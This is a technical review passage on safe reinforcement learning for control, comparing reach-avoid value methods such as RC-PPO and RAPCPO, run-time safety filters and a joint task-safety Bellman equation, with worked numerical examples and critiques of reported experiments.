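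The second phase replaces the random policy with its most probable action in each state and retrains the value function to match. It then finds the smallest successful budget by bisection. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps narrow a range of 100 units to about 0.1. The vehicle can repeat this search at every state it visits, or another network can learn the results in advance.

The search looks for the budget at which V crosses 0, so errors in V carry over directly to the budget. Near 12 in the table, V changes by 1 for each unit of budget. If the network's value is 0.5 too high, the vehicle gets a budget of 12.5. If it is 0.5 too low, the vehicle gets 11.5, which is too little to reach the dock.

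Averaging in the present margin raises the value, which makes the budget larger than necessary. So and colleagues prove that a successful run still has a negative value if γ is close enough to 1 and every negative margin is at least some fixed distance below 0. They create this gap below 0 by setting ℓ to −300 throughout the target set. The budget term has no such gap, because a vehicle that arrives with 0.5 units left has a new margin of −0.5, however negative ℓ is. In the worst case, with a margin of 100 at every step before arrival at step 50 and γ = 0.99, the value stays positive unless the vehicle arrives with at least about 65 units left.

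### What RC-PPO achieved

In simulation, So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six tasks, including a pendulum, a drone in a city with wind and a fixed-wing aircraft. The comparison methods seldom reached the target when they received a reward only on arrival. With an additional reward for getting closer, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's cumulative cost was up to 57% lower.

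The trajectories show how RC-PPO used less energy. It swung a pendulum with a weak motor upright over several swings, which took longer but used much less energy. Part of the drone's energy use was constant, so RC-PPO reduced the total by first flying downwind, which made the drone arrive sooner.

The comparison methods might have done badly because their weights were poorly chosen. To test this, So and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on a grid of 75 combinations of goal reward, penalty for not being at the goal, and cost weight. RC-PPO did better than the best trade-offs between cost and reach rate from these combinations. This is fairly strong evidence that the formulation matters, not just the tuning.

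The evidence on randomness is much more limited. On the pendulum task, which has no failure set, So and colleagues added noise to the actions of trained policies. RC-PPO still reached the target every time, but its cost advantage shrank.

| Method | Additional cost, no noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO with a small cost weight | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |

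Without noise, RC-PPO's additional cost was 62% below that of the next best method. With large noise, the difference was 12%.

The theory also assumes a deterministic system, and So and colleagues point out that this rules out domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for the real world by varying the simulator during training.

They also acknowledge that the flag does not always distinguish a safe failure from an unsafe one. A vehicle that stops 2 metres short of the dock can have the same value as one that hits a worker at that distance, because the value records only the best margin along the way. When the vehicle starts somewhere from which it cannot reach the dock, nothing in the algorithm favours the safe failure.

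*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) extends the budget variable to groups of agents, but with a safety constraint instead of a reach-avoid one. The agents train together on policies that take the budget as an input. At run time, each agent finds its own smallest safe budget using only its own observations.

### RAPCPO: save battery inside the set, improve success outside it

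Reach-Avoid Probability-Constrained Policy Optimization (RAPCPO), by Pan and colleagues, has no budget variable. It estimates where the current policy already succeeds often enough and minimises cost only there. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The vehicle runs the current policy and records states, actions, costs and margins.
2. Two critics learn from these records. The reach-avoid critic Q(x, a) moves towards max{ g(x), min{ ℓ(x), γQ(x′, a′) } }, and the cost critic moves towards the usual c + γQ_c(x′, a′).
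3. The algorithm places each visited state inside or outside the set where V ≤ −pMφ.
4. Outside the set, the policy update lowers V/φ and ignores cost. Inside, it lowers both the cost and the reach-avoid value.
5. If the run reached the target safely, the network for φ learns from it. If not, φ stays as it is.

The condition in step 3 is that the normalised estimate −V/(Mφ) is at least p. In the 50-step trip with a 95% chance of success, V was −0.545 and φ was 0.605, with M = 1 and γ = 0.99. For p = 0.5, V must be at most −0.303, so the starting state is inside the set and the vehicle begins to save battery there. For p = 0.95, V must be at most −0.575, so the starting state is outside the set even though the policy succeeds with probability 0.95. The estimate is too low because a crash counts as +M.

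Without φ, the condition would be V ≤ −pM, which penalises distance. If the same trip took 150 steps, V would be −0.199. The state would be well inside the set with φ, where the threshold is −0.111, but far outside it without φ, where the threshold is −0.5. Without φ, a vehicle that starts far from the dock would therefore never learn to save battery. The effect is weaker at γ = 0.999, which Pan and colleagues use in their experiments. V is then −0.775 and the state meets the condition with or without φ, so φ should matter mainly on longer trips or where success is less certain.

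Pan and colleagues define the problem using the largest feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can attain p. The algorithm cannot compute that set, so it uses the current policy's feasible set instead, which creates the same circularity as in RESPO. Errors that make the set too large are more worrying than those that make it too small. For example, if φ is too low, the vehicle minimises cost in states where it should still be learning to reach the target.

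### How a policy gradient passes through a clamped value

Step 4 needs the gradient of V with respect to the policy's parameters, and the minimum and maximum complicate it. For an ordinary return, each state's value depends on the value of the next state, so the policy-gradient theorem adds up the effect of changing the action probabilities at the current state and every later one.

A clamp cuts the chain. If γV(x′) is larger than ℓ(x), the value after the action is simply ℓ(x), and a slightly better or worse policy from x′ onwards does not change it. The same happens in the target and failure sets, where the margins fix the value. Pan and colleagues take over a device that So and colleagues introduced for RC-PPO. They imagine that, whenever a clamp is active, the run jumps to an absorbing state and stays there. Nothing that happens later can then influence the value, which is just what the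 clamp implies. On this modified process, the gradient has its familiar form:

∇V(x) ∝ E[ Q(x̃, a) ∇ log π(a | x̃) ]

The average is over the states x̃ that the modified process visits from x, and over the policy's actions a. (The condition for the jump that Pan and colleagues print has non-strict inequalities, which hold even when ℓ sets the value, so it would miss that clamp. The derivation needs strict ones.)

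So and colleagues acknowledge that the modified process is hard to simulate during learning, and they sample from ordinary runs instead. RAPCPO's pseudocode does the same. The update therefore includes states beyond the point where the chain is cut. The terms from these states still have some use, since the states have values of their own that training should improve, but the update no longer follows the gradient in the theorem.

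Clamping can also leave the policy without a signal. Suppose ℓ is 0.1 at some state, and two actions lead to discounted next values of 0.5 and 0.3. The second action is better, but Q is 0.1 for both, so the update does not favour it. With ℓ = 0.6, Q would be 0.5 and 0.3, and the update could favour the second action. A small ℓ outside the target gives a tighter certificate but can remove this signal, so a designer has to balance the two.

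PPO uses the advantage, which is how much an action improves on the policy's average at that state, rather than Q directly. A one-step estimate of the advantage relies heavily on the critic, while a many-step estimate relies more on the observed trajectory but is noisier. Generalized advantage estimation combines estimates of different lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. For ordinary returns, the k-step estimate sums k rewards and the critic's value after those steps. For a max-min value, Pan and colleagues start from the critic's value k steps ahead and apply the clamped update backwards k times.

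Suppose the critic's values at the first three states of a run are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6, and the vehicle reaches the dock at step 3. With M = 1, γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 0.1 outside the target:

| Steps used | Target for the first state | Advantage (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 × (−0.4) = −0.396 | −0.096 |
| 2 | 0.99² × (−0.6) = −0.588 | −0.288 |
| 3 | 0.99³ × (−1) = −0.970 | −0.670 |

With λ = 0.95, the combined advantage is −0.62, because the complete run carries about 90% of the weight. (Both papers print a factor of 1/(1 − λ) in front of the weighted sum, where an average requires (1 − λ)/λ.)

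If the vehicle had crashed at step 3 instead, the clamp would have replaced 0.99 with 0.1 one step earlier, and the target for the first state would have been 0.098. This is only slightly above the target of 0 for a vehicle that waits forever, while a success gives a target of −0.970. With a small ℓ, the algorithm therefore learns much more from the difference between arriving and not arriving than from the difference between crashing and waiting.

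### When saving battery and arriving safely conflict

Inside the set, RAPCPO has two gradients. Let r be the direction in parameter space that improves the reach-avoid value fastest, and c the direction that reduces cost fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, a small step along r increases cost, and a small step along c worsens the reach-avoid value.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Take r = (1, 0) and c = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. The projections are

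- r − (r·c / c·c) c = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)
- c − (c·r / r·r) r = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

and their sum is (0.5, 1.5). Its inner product is 0.5 with r and 1 with c, so a small step in this direction improves both. The plain sum r + c is (0, 1), which reduces cost but makes no progress on reach-avoid. In general, the inner products of the projected sum with r and c are |r|² sin²θ and |c|² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. They are never negative, and they vanish when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

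Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex objectives and a small enough step, the procedure ends either at the minimum of the objectives' sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, where that sum may be higher. They expect sampling noise to make exact opposition rare in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the procedure has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

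Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the projection to safe reinforcement learning, with rules for when to use it. In one version, the policy update optimises only safety if the measured cost is more than 20 above the limit, and only reward if it is more than 20 below. Between those thresholds, it combines the two gradients, projecting them if they conflict. RAPCPO keeps the safety-only regime outside its set and the combined regime inside it, but has no counterpart to the reward-only regime. However far the estimated success probability is above p, the update is still designed to raise it, and still removes the part of the cost gradient that would lower it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the success probability therefore typically ends up above p. Their original problem allows a lower probability, as long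 as it is at least p, in exchange for a lower cost.

The projection does not enforce the constraint either, and Pan and colleagues state that RAPCPO does not impose reach-avoid feasibility at every iteration. The inner products describe small steps and averages over many states, so an update can improve the average while one state drops below p and leaves the set. Later updates are meant to bring that state back. The gradient from outside the set is also added after the projection and can undo its effect. If that gradient is (0, −2) in the example above, the total is (0.5, −0.5). Its inner product with c is −1, so the cost inside the set goes up.

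*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves conflicts between reward and cost in action space instead of parameter space. It does so for exploration, to find a direction that raises the optimistic estimate of reward without raising that of cost. RAPCPO compares two gradients averaged over a batch, which can agree even if saving battery and arriving safely conflict at particular states.

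### The experiments

Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO with p = 0.5 on five tasks from the RC-PPO experiments. PointGoal, FixedWing and Pendulum are deterministic, while Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah have 10% Gaussian noise on the actions. In Safety Hopper, a one-legged robot must pass under a barrier and bring its head into a small target circle. In Safety HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner must get its feet over a hurdle on the way to its target.

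The comparison methods were RC-PPO, RESPO, PPO with a fixed weight on cost, and two methods with stricter cost constraints, CPPO and Sauté. CPPO limits the average cost of the worst runs, and Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state.

With the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the target in 78.49% of runs on PointGoal and 88.67% on FixedWing, compared with 62.29% and 73.98% for RC-PPO. On Pendulum, the two methods found similar energy-pumping strategies with comparable costs. Pan and colleagues also trained RC-PPO for twice as long to make the cost comparison fairer.

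They report average costs separately for successful runs, unsuccessful runs and all runs. The average for all runs is a weighted average of the other two, so the three figures determine the success rate. On PointGoal, RAPCPO's averages are 58.23, 74.07 and 61.53, which means about 79% of runs succeeded. The same calculation gives the success rates below for every method, listed next to the average cost of a successful run.

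| Method | PointGoal | FixedWing | Safety Hopper | Safety HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 58 (79%) | 36 (89%) | 42 (91%) | 40 (78%) |
| RC-PPO | 101 (76%) | 54 (87%) | 64 (92%) | 66 (77%) |
| RESPO | 125 (80%) | 76 (92%) | 72 (95%) | 78 (84%) |
| PPO, fixed weight | 224 (72%) | 192 (82%) | 102 (85%) | 111 (75%) |
| CPPO | 83 (45%) | 43 (45%) | 59 (52%) | 47 (37%) |
| Sauté | 61 (39%) | 36 (36%) | 47 (43%) | 42 (35%) |

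RAPCPO's implied rates are within four percentage points of those Pan and colleagues report directly, so small differences in the table mean little. RC-PPO's implied rates on PointGoal and FixedWing are much higher than its rates with equal training, which suggests that the implied rates come from the longer runs. With the extra training, RC-PPO succeeded about as often as RAPCPO.

The cost reduction is the more convincing result. Successful runs had 34% to 42% lower costs with RAPCPO than with RC-PPO. RESPO appears to have succeeded at least as often as RAPCPO on all four tasks, but the costs of its successful runs were about twice as high. Its success rate does not fit the claim that RAPCPO had higher reach rates than every other method on the noisy tasks. Sauté's costs are close to RAPCPO's, but they come from the minority of runs that succeeded, which may well have been the easy ones.

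Pan and colleagues compared the max-min equation with the indicator equation, and also trained RAPCPO without φ. Removing φ raised the cost, as one would expect if distant states drop out of the set and the vehicle stops minimising cost there.

The tasks may not meet the theorem's condition that the target margin be positive everywhere outside the target set. The formula that So and colleagues print for Hopper gives a margin of −20 at a horizontal distance of 0.2 from the target's centre, although the target's radius is 0.1. If Pan and colleagues reused this formula with M = 300, a robot that stayed at that point forever would have a "certified" success probability of 6.7%. The error is small compared with p = 0.5, but it would make the bound invalid.

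### How fair the comparison is

Of the comparison methods, only RC-PPO solved the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. Pan and colleagues, like So and colleagues, argue that this problem cannot be posed as a constrained Markov decision process. RESPO, CPPO and Sauté therefore maximised a reward for arrival, subject to a limit on cost and a limit of zero on expected failures. PPO with a fixed weight combined the reward, cost and failures in one sum.

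The argument is too strong for undiscounted sums and a single starting state, and a recent result weakens it further. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows that a probabilistic reach-avoid problem with finitely many states can be formulated and solved as a constrained decision process with average rewards. This result does not directly provide a method for a simulated robot with continuous states, but it means that the comparison tests only particular discounted versions of the constrained approach.

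Pan and colleagues set the limit on cost to the average minimum cost that RAPCPO had achieved, which they describe as giving every method a comparable tolerance. But a method that cannot quite match RAPCPO's efficiency will be unable to meet this limit, and training it to do so may make it reach the goal less often. This may partly explain why CPPO and Sauté succeeded so rarely. The limit of zero on failures has a similar problem on the noisy tasks, where perhaps no policy can rule out a collision.

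Discounting could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. RAPCPO used γ = 0.999, while the comparison methods used 0.99 because they did worse at 0.999. If a robot uses energy at a steady rate for 200 steps, the sum discounted at 0.99 is only 43% of the real total, so a limit of 58 on the discounted sum would allow a real total of 134. If the limit was an undiscounted average, discounting alone could explain why RESPO used about twice as much energy as RAPCPO.

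So and colleagues had tried three cost limits for CPPO, as well as their grid of 75 reward settings. Pan and colleagues used one limit and one fixed weight, so their results are weaker evidence of what well-tuned alternatives could achieve. RC-PPO is the fairest comparison on the deterministic tasks because it addresses the same problem, but it was not designed for the noisy ones.

### What p controls

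Pan and colleagues varied p on Safety Hopper, and the results do not fit the expected reading of p as a minimum success rate, under which p = 0.5 would give the lowest-cost policy that succeeds at least half the time.

| p | Reach rate | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | very low | minimal |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | high | moderate |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | only marginally higher | rises sharply |

At p = 0, the robot hardly moved. The feasible set then contains every state with V ≤ 0. A robot that never reaches the target and never fails has a value of exactly 0, so standing still counts as feasible. Pan and colleagues attribute the result to a reach-avoid signal that was too weak relative to the cost.

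The reach rate was high for all p between 0.1 and 0.7, because RAPCPO's update inside the set keeps raising the success probability. If p fixed that probability, training with p = 0.2 would produce a policy that saves energy by failing much more often than one trained with p = 0.7.

At thresholds of p = 0.8 and above, the noise makes it hard for states to qualify, so the cost term applies to fewer of them. The way the estimate counts failures makes this worse. If every failed run ends in a crash on its last step, and the equation averages before it clamps, the normalised estimate is 2P − 1, where P is the true probability of success. A threshold of p = 0.5 then requires a true probability of 0.75, and p = 0.8 requires 0.9. At p = 1, only certain success qualifies, and under noise the algorithm almost stops minimising cost.

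In practice, p is a tuning parameter that controls how soon the algorithm starts to account for cost. A user can adjust it until the balance looks right, but has to measure the resulting success probability separately.

The reported reach rates also do not test the requirement as Pan and colleagues state it, because the requirement applies to each state separately and the rates are averages over starts. PointGoal is deterministic, so if the final policy is too, each start either always succeeds or always fails. In that case, the 21.5% of runs that failed came from starts with a success probability of 0, well below 0.5. Success may have been impossible from some of these starts, since So and colleagues' version of the task can place the robot inside a hazard at the beginning, but the average does not show how many.

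Work on planning suggests that a method can make its result depend on the safety threshold. In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) seek to minimise conditional cost while guaranteeing a given probability of reaching the goal. The best policy is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies that depend on past costs, much as RC-PPO's policy depends on its remaining budget. On classical benchmarks, their method could produce the full range of trade-offs between success and cost, whereas the result of the constrained decision process they used for comparison depended on the penalty parameter instead of the safety threshold.

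## One value function for task and safety, compared with a run-time filter

RAPCPO and the other methods so far build safety into the policy during training. A safety filter is separate from the task policy. An engineer first trains a safety value, usually an avoid value, together with a fallback policy that steers away from failure. Any other policy can then pursue the task by proposing an action at every step. The filter executes the proposed action if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise executes a safe one.

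### What an exact filter guarantees

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter using the largest feasible set. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in that set. A perfect filter always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. A system that starts in the set therefore stays in it forever, whatever the task policy proposes. This guarantee covers training as well as later use, because even an untrained network's random proposals cannot cause a failure.

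When the warehouse vehicle drives towards a shelf at the fixed speed used earlier, the largest feasible set ends 4.5 metres from the shelf. A perfect filter does nothing until the next step would take the vehicle closer than that, and then applies full braking.

If the noise is Gaussian and the safe region is bounded, no action meets the condition on every possible next state, so the largest feasible set is empty. Oh and colleagues assume the set is not empty, which in practice usually means that disturbances are bounded.

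A perfect filter also enforces safety after arrival, so it can be too cautious for a reach-avoid task. For example, it would slow down a vehicle that would otherwise pass through a dock and then hit a wall.

### A filter built on a reach-avoid value

A filter can still use reach-avoid values if the system can be kept safe forever once it reaches the target. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small target set from which a known controller can do this. For the warehouse vehicle, the target could be standing still in an empty bay. The vehicle can then also be kept safe forever from any state where it can reach the bay without a failure, whatever the disturbance.

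They train a policy, an adversary that chooses disturbances, and a value network on the averaged reach-avoid equation. At run time, the filter uses only the policy, and it checks each proposed action as follows:

1. It simulates 25 steps without disturbances, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the learned policy.
2. It solves a convex optimisation problem to find a feedback controller that holds the system near this trajectory. The solution also gives an upper bound on the reach-avoid value of every trajectory that the disturbances could cause.
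3. If the bound is at most 0, the filter executes the proposal and stores the plan. Otherwise it continues with the last stored plan, and when that plan ends, the known controller takes over.

Li, Hu and colleagues prove that the system never violates its constraints if the first check succeeds. If a later check fails, a stored plan still leads to the target. The proof assumes a smooth, known model, bounded disturbances and a bound on the linearisation error. It does not depend on the network's accuracy, so a badly trained policy does not make the filter unsafe, although it makes the filter reject more proposals.

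The test system was a pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright with limited torque. The states that passed the check covered almost all of the largest feasible set, which was computed separately on a grid. Far fewer states passed with a policy trained to reach the target as fast as possible.

A check took 0.145 seconds on average. A robust predictive controller, which also optimises the trajectory, took 5.20 seconds, or 36 times as long, though the paper's text gives a factor of 40 to 50. The pendulum's control step was 0.05 seconds, so both methods were too slow for real time as measured.

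### Does a filter cost performance?

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that filters intervene only near the boundary of the safe set. A task policy that ignores safety keeps trying to cross this boundary, which makes the motion erratic and jerky. They consider this especially undesirable when a person shares control.

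Suppose the task policy learned to drive in an empty hall, and a shelf now stands between the vehicle and the dock. The policy drives straight at the shelf until the filter brakes. At half the speed, the vehicle's stopping distance falls from 4 metres to 1, so the filter soon lets it accelerate again, then brakes again. The vehicle jerks forward until it stops in front of the shelf, and it never drives around it.

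Oh and colleagues reply that the task policy should train with the filter in place. The filter then counts as part of the environment, so a proposed action's effect and reward are those of the action the filter executes. A vehicle stuck at the shelf earns little reward, so the policy learns to drive around the shelf.

They prove that the best return in this filtered environment equals the best return of any policy that never fails. A policy that proposes only safe actions earns the same return with or without the filter, because the filter leaves those actions unchanged. No policy can earn more than the best safe one, because the filter executes only safe actions whatever the policy proposes. The filtered environment is also an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes with bounded rewards converges here too.

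The proof requires a perfect filter. A filter that brakes at 8 metres when 4.5 would be enough may rule out an aisle that the best policy has to use. The theorem also covers only the return, which doesn't reflect a jerky ride unless the reward penalises it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, which drove to a goal between pillars in one task and circled as fast as possible inside a square wall in another. They used two filters with the same kind of learned fallback policy. One used the learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could stop safely.

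The simulating filter had no violations during training in any of the five runs on each task. The value-based filter had some because its network was not exact, but it had fewer than either comparison method. One comparison method limited the expected cost, and the other ended an episode at the first violation. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as with the comparison methods.

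On the circling task, the simulating filter produced a clearly higher return than the value-based one and learned fastest. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented the crashes that fast driving near a wall would otherwise cause, so more of the data came from useful driving. The theorem applies only to the end of training, so it does not cover this benefit.

### Many proposals, one executed action

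Even if the best policy exists in the filtered environment, a gradient method may not find it. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the vehicle may accelerate by at most 1 in some state, and the policy proposes 3, 5 or 9. The filter replaces each with 1, so the next state and the reward are the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. An accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal above 1, so it gives the policy no gradient there. If the best acceleration is 0.5, a policy that proposes 5 receives no signal to lower its proposal.

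With several action dimensions, this kind of filter removes only the part of the gradient that points across the boundary, so the policy can still learn to steer. A filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with one fallback action, as in the tests by Oh and colleagues, removes the whole gradient when the proposal is unsafe. Training still converged in those tests. The policy was stochastic, so it could sometimes propose safe actions and learn their value.

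Markgraf and colleagues do not dispute that the optimum survives. They prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. What differs is the learning:

- If the filter belongs to the environment, the critic has to learn the flat region from data. An inaccurate critic may have some slope there, and this error can help the policy escape.
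- If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the gradient passes through the projection. Its derivative across the boundary is exactly 0, so the policy cannot benefit from an error in the critic.
- For algorithms with random policies that learn only the value of states, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

They compared both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. With a deterministic policy, the filter in the environment performed clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Some runs with the filter in the policy did not converge.

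The usual remedy is a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. If w = 0.5 and the executed action is 1, the penalty is 0.5 × (5 − 1)² = 8 for a proposal of 5 and 2 for a proposal of 3, so the gradient again points towards safe actions. For a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues add a second critic that learns the discounted sum of future penalties. The filter in the policy did at least as well as a penalised filter in the environment when trained with either this critic or a simpler extra loss, whichever suited the task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

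Markgraf and colleagues note that a penalty changes the training objective. It need not change the best policy, since a policy that proposes only safe actions is never penalized. But a stochastic policy whose best action lies on the boundary of the safe set will sometimes overshoot and be penalized. This may explain why the remedies slightly lowered the stochastic policy's return on the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles.

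### The joint Bellman equation

Rao and colleagues combine the task and safety in one value function, which a single policy maximises. They use no run-time filter, so there is no override to cause jerks and no projection to cause aliasing.

Because this value function contains rewards, larger values are better, and Rao and colleagues use a margin that is positive where the system is safe. In the present convention, that margin is −g. Let S(x, a) be the avoid value, with its sign reversed, of taking action a and then following the current policy. It is positive if the policy stays safe. The constant K converts margins into units of reward. For a deterministic system without disturbances, the joint equation is

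Q(x, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, −K g(x) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(x′, a′), K S(x, a) }

(The full version averages over random next states and includes an adversary that sees the action before it picks a disturbance.)

The first term covers the 1 − γ chance that the episode ends now, in which case the agent gets the smaller of this step's reward and the scaled margin. In the second term the episode continues, and the agent gets what the task would yield from here, r + max Q, capped at K S. If safety limits neither minimum, the terms add up to r + γ max Q(x′, a′), as in the ordinary Bellman equation. If the cap is lower than the task value, it replaces that value, and no later reward can make up for it, whereas a large enough reward could in a weighted sum of reward and safety.

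The choice of K matters a great deal. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 per step, the best next value is 100, γ is 0.99 and the nearest shelf is 2.5 metres away. S is the smallest clearance, beyond the required half metre, that the policy will have from now on (ignoring discounting in S).

| S (metres) | Joint value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 49.5 |
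| −0.005 | 0.005 | −4.9 |
| −0.2 | −0.188 | −198 |

With K = 1, the cap applies in every row. The policy would maximise its clearance and ignore the task, and an action that leads to a slight violation still has a positive value. With K = 1,000, the unsafe actions have clearly negative values, and the cap no longer applies once the clearance exceeds about 0.1 metres. A larger K therefore lets the vehicle operate closer to the edge of the safe region. Rao and colleagues prove that, for finite problems and under further assumptions, learning converges to the best return a safe policy can earn if K is large enough. A very large K can make training numerically unstable, so they recommend tuning it as high as is practical.

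Rao and colleagues learn S with the averaged avoid equation, so S can have the wrong sign for distant crashes, and K cannot correct it.

They also show that the joint value can be interpreted as a stopping problem, in which an inspector can end the run at any step. The agent collects discounted rewards until then, and receives one last payment when the run ends. For γ near 1, this payment is almost entirely K S. The inspector picks the moment that leaves the agent worst off. If the policy is comfortably safe, the last payment would be larger than the remaining rewards, so the inspector lets the run continue. If the policy is heading for a crash, the payment is negative, so the inspector stops the run, and the agent also loses the rewards it would have collected before the crash.

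The cap comes from the same policy that the joint value produces, whereas a filter uses the safest policy available. The cap and the policy therefore depend on each other, as in RESPO. If the current policy would crash after every next action, the cap is negative for all of them, and the best action is the one with the highest safety value. The safety value is learned faster than the joint value to keep up with the changing policy.

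As with RESPO, the agent can crash while learning this way. Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would require safe starting conditions and a safe way to explore, and they assume neither. A valid filter keeps the agent safe from the first step of training.

### Eleven tasks with an adversary

The neural version, JointSAC, trains a controller against an adversary that tries to cause violations or stop the robot from making progress. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated tasks, three standard and eight with a speed limit. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each resulting policy 300 times, for a total of 1,500 evaluations per method and task. The table shows the mean return, with the mean safety cost in brackets.

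| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v4 | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| InvertedPendulum-v4 | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) | 1,000 (0.00) |
| Walker2d-v4 | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant, speed limit v0 | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Ant, speed limit v1 | 941 (0.00) | 633 (0.00) | 63 (1.03) | 582 (0.97) |
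| HalfCheetah, speed limit v0 | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit v1 | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) | 1,687 (0.47) |
| Hopper, speed limit v0 | 1,056 (0.00) | 974 (0.00) | 1,016 (1.38) | 1,046 (17.06) |
| Hopper, speed limit v1 | 1,329 (0.02) | 1,001 (0.00) | 1,274 (4.11) | 1,027 (0.00) |
| Walker2d, speed limit v0 | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) | 462 (0.76) |
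| Walker2d, speed limit v1 | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

JointSAC got more reward than the filter on every task except the inverted pendulum, where both got almost the maximum. The two were closer on safety. Each had a mean cost of 0.00 on seven tasks, and the filter had a lower cost on both Hopper tasks where JointSAC's cost was above zero. The filter's worst results were on the speed-limited Walker2d. An exact filter would have had no violations there, so the learned safety value must have been wrong in some states.

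No method's mean cost on Hopper-v4 exceeds 1, which suggests that a run ends at its first failure with a cost of 1. If so, a mean cost of 0.03 means that about 45 of the 1,500 runs failed.

A Lagrangian method had a higher return than JointSAC on five tasks. On the pendulum, the difference was tiny and the cost was 0. On the other four, the higher return came with more violations. On Walker2d-v4, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,963 and a mean cost of 0.25, while JointSAC had a return of 2,870. PPO-Lagrangian's results also varied much more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,139 against 320 for JointSAC. A fifth method, PCPO, which projects policy updates onto a cost constraint, never had a higher return than JointSAC.

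Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy trained under a perfect filter can earn as much as any safe policy, so the filter's shortfall of 2,000 against JointSAC on Hopper-v4 suggests a problem with this filter or its use in training, not with filters in general. The learned filter may have been too restrictive, or the task policy may not have learned to work with it. On Walker2d-v4, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so the 973 earned with the filter is about what a robot would earn by standing still. The experiment still shows that a joint value can avoid this problem in practice.

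### Staying safe after arrival

The joint equation demands safety at all times but leaves arrival to the reward. The reach-avoid value includes arrival but ignores what happens next. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, define a value that covers both, which they call Reach-Always-Avoid. In the present convention, a trajectory's score is

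max{ min over t of ℓ(x_t), max over t of g(x_t) }

In the earlier run that reached the dock at step 3 and had an accident at step 4, the lowest target margin was −1 and the highest failure margin was 0.4. The run's reach-avoid score was −0.5, which counts as a success, but its new score is 0.4, which counts as a failure.

Sharpless and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, two familiar problems are enough to solve this one. The first is to compute the avoid value V_A. The second is an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a stricter target margin:

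ℓ̃(x) = max{ ℓ(x), V_A(x) }

A state now counts as an arrival only if it is in the target set and the vehicle can stay safe forever from there. At the dock, a vehicle moving too fast to stop before the wall has a negative ℓ but a positive V_A, so it has not arrived, while one in the same place that is slow enough to stop has. The designer no longer has to restrict the target set to stationary vehicles by hand.

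A policy trained to reach the target under a perfect safety filter could succeed from the same states as a policy based on the reach-avoid value function, because a run that never fails stays within the largest feasible set. The reach-avoid value also tests whether the vehicle can reach the dock.

The best action can now depend on the past. For example, if a vehicle can reach the dock only through a narrow gap, it should drive through the gap before it has visited the dock but has no reason to do so afterwards, even from the same state. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add the best target margin and the worst failure margin so far to the state. They prove that no further information about the past would improve the best achievable score.

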